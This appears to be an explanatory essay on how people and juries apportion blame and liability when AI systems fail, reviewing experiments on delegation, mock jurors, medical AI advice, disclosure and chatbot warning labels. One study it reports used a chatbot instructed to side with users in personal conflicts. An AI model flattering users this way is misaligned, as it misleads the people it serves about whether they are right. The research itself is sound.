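*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people are treated more leniently when a task they delegated to a machine goes wrong. The experiment used real money and involved 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's payment. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm with the same error rate for others. The person affected could then raise or cut the delegator's pay by up to €4.

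People who delegated to an algorithm that failed received an average bonus of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for people in the same group whose own answers had failed (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human made no significant difference to the bonus.

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment better than human delegates do, but they report no direct test of this. Delegators received an average of €1.30 when a machine failed and €0.83 when a human did. The published averages and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also judged the person who used the algorithm, not whoever had built it. They were not significantly more likely to delegate to a machine than to a person.

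### When the machine cannot take a share

A real jury cannot assign fault to an AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors reassign the AI's share of fault when they are told this. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI in two scenarios each, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's data. The jurors then learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided the fault again. Before learning this, 36% had assigned the AI some fault in at least one scenario.

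Three jurors first gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were very different. The last column shows what the deployer would owe on a $1 million loss if it paid only its own share.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $550,000 |
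| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $470,000 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | $300,000 |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second increased everyone else's share in proportion. The third greatly increased the victim's and the user's shares and cut the deployer's. If the user had no money, the victim would collect $250,000 less under the third juror's division than under the first's.

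In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user, even though the deployer could have taken all of it. That figure includes people who, like the second juror, only scaled up the other parties' shares in proportion. Allowing for this, the victim or user still gained blame in 27% of cases, which is the better measure. Even that may be too high, because some people may have just changed their minds, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without learning about the AI's legal status.

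The study also gives little support to the idea that people blame AI because they see a mind in it. People who attributed more planning or feeling to the AI systems they use every day blamed the AI in the stories only slightly more, if at all. Joo used a different measure, asking participants about the AI in the story itself.

### The nearest human operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish expected blame to fall on people rather than machines. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who remain legally responsible while software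 flies the plane.

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, but the company had paid a settlement to members of the victim's family soon after the crash.

Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed the user less when the AI chose the crime, which seems to contradict Elish. But their user was a member of the public who wanted money, while a pilot or safety driver has a duty to supervise the machine. People may judge a supervisor more harshly for letting the machine fail.

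Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the American evidence similarly and extend the question to countries where court-appointed experts assess liability. Supervisors can apparently reduce their blame by agreeing with an AI, but that is a poor reason for doctors to trust it. These experiments measured judgments of the doctor's liability, so they do not show how much participants would have blamed the AI's developer.

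In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. The *Benavides* jury also divided responsibility, assigning most of the fault to the driver and a third to Tesla.

Companies can encourage people to blame users. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, told 586 Americans about a fictional airline whose chatbot had failed. A news story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers, and the airline then blamed the customers. If the news had blamed anyone other than the customers, the airline's reputation score was 3.5 out of 7 when its reply lacked sympathy and about 4.3 when it expressed sympathy. The airline was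 a deployer, and the study measured its reputation, not its liability. Because the airline always blamed the customers, the study does not show whether accepting responsibility would have worked better.

### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosing a conflict of interest can lead advisers to exaggerate more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had inspected it closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the incentive was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

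*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations for why advisers might mislead people more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that disclosure gives them moral permission to mislead. Later experiments have produced mixed results, and some suggest that feedback or penalties can prevent the harm. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) replies that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

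The finding about listeners probably applies to AI warnings, because a user who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes still has to guess which answers are wrong. The finding about advisers is harder to apply, because adding a warning does not make a model's answers worse. Staff at a developer might feel freer to release a flawed model after warning everyone about it, but the coin-jar experiment did not test that. The advisers also disclosed a reason to mislead, whereas most AI warnings describe a fault in the product.

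### What chatbot warnings change

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested warnings on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). Each person discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no label, and some saw a label identifying the chatbot only as AI. Others were warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these were also told that this harms relationships.

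The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels slightly reduced moral trust in the chatbot (by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations), but people remained about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to repair the conflict. The results do not rule out a small effect, up to about 0.2 standard deviations, on how right people felt.

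Warnings about specific weaknesses may work better than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, describing where a system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, also found that disclaimers did not reliably lead people to seek a second opinion.

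These studies measured trust and behaviour rather than blame, but they matter to a court deciding whether a warning was a sufficient precaution. In the earlier example, the developer could skip the $300,000 fix only if its warning prevented at least 40% of the accidents, and a label that barely changes behaviour would prevent far fewer.

Such a warning could still make a jury blame whoever ignored it. In one scenario used by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, a weight-loss plan harmed a man who had ignored the AI's suggestion to see a doctor. Mock jurors assigned him 64% of the fault on average, although the researchers had designed the story to imply about 50%. Every juror read about the suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of his share was due to it. If jurors blame people heavily for ignoring ineffective warnings, developers have a reason to keep issuing them.

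### Whether an unexplained decision attracts less blame

An AI system's opacity seems to make little difference to blame, at least in experiments. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 participants read about a technology firm that used an AI system to hire programmers and turned down an applicant. They rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the firm deserved. Across the three studies, whether the AI could explain its decisions had no detectable effect on blame for the AI, the developer or the firm.

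A developer therefore should not expect sympathy for being unable to explain its model. But the participants already knew from the vignette that the AI had rejected Taylor. In court, opacity may help a developer by leaving jurors unsure what the model did or whether a safety test would have stopped it.

### From a questionnaire to a verdict

Real jurors hear lawyers dispute the facts, see internal documents, follow a judge's instructions and have to agree with one another. They also decide who should pay, which people treat differently from who is to blame. Earlier research cited by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found that people held both users and developers responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Another study they cite found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but were also more suspicious of people who said they had been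 injured. A developer cannot tell from a vignette which of these attitudes would prevail at trial.

None of these experiments tests all three defences against a company that trains frontier models. A new experiment could do this by showing people a recorded trial about the cold store, with lawyers for both sides. Eight versions of the trial would vary whether the developer had published a specific warning before the accident, whether it argued that nobody can explain the model, and whether it said that the armed forces rely on it. Participants would decide whether the developer had been careless, divide the fault among the owner, the property company and the developer, and set any punitive damages.

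If the developer's share typically varied by 25 percentage points from one juror to the next, the study would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change caused by any one defence. It would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting whether two defences together moved the share by five points more than the sum of their separate effects.

The warning should describe the behaviour that caused the damage, because the blame-avoidance and exposure views then lead to opposite predictions about the developer's share of the blame. A judge might keep the security argument from a real jury, but jurors could already have heard it in the news. Some participants should deliberate in groups before giving a verdict, because deliberation in mock trials has often pushed punitive awards above what the typical juror wanted beforehand.
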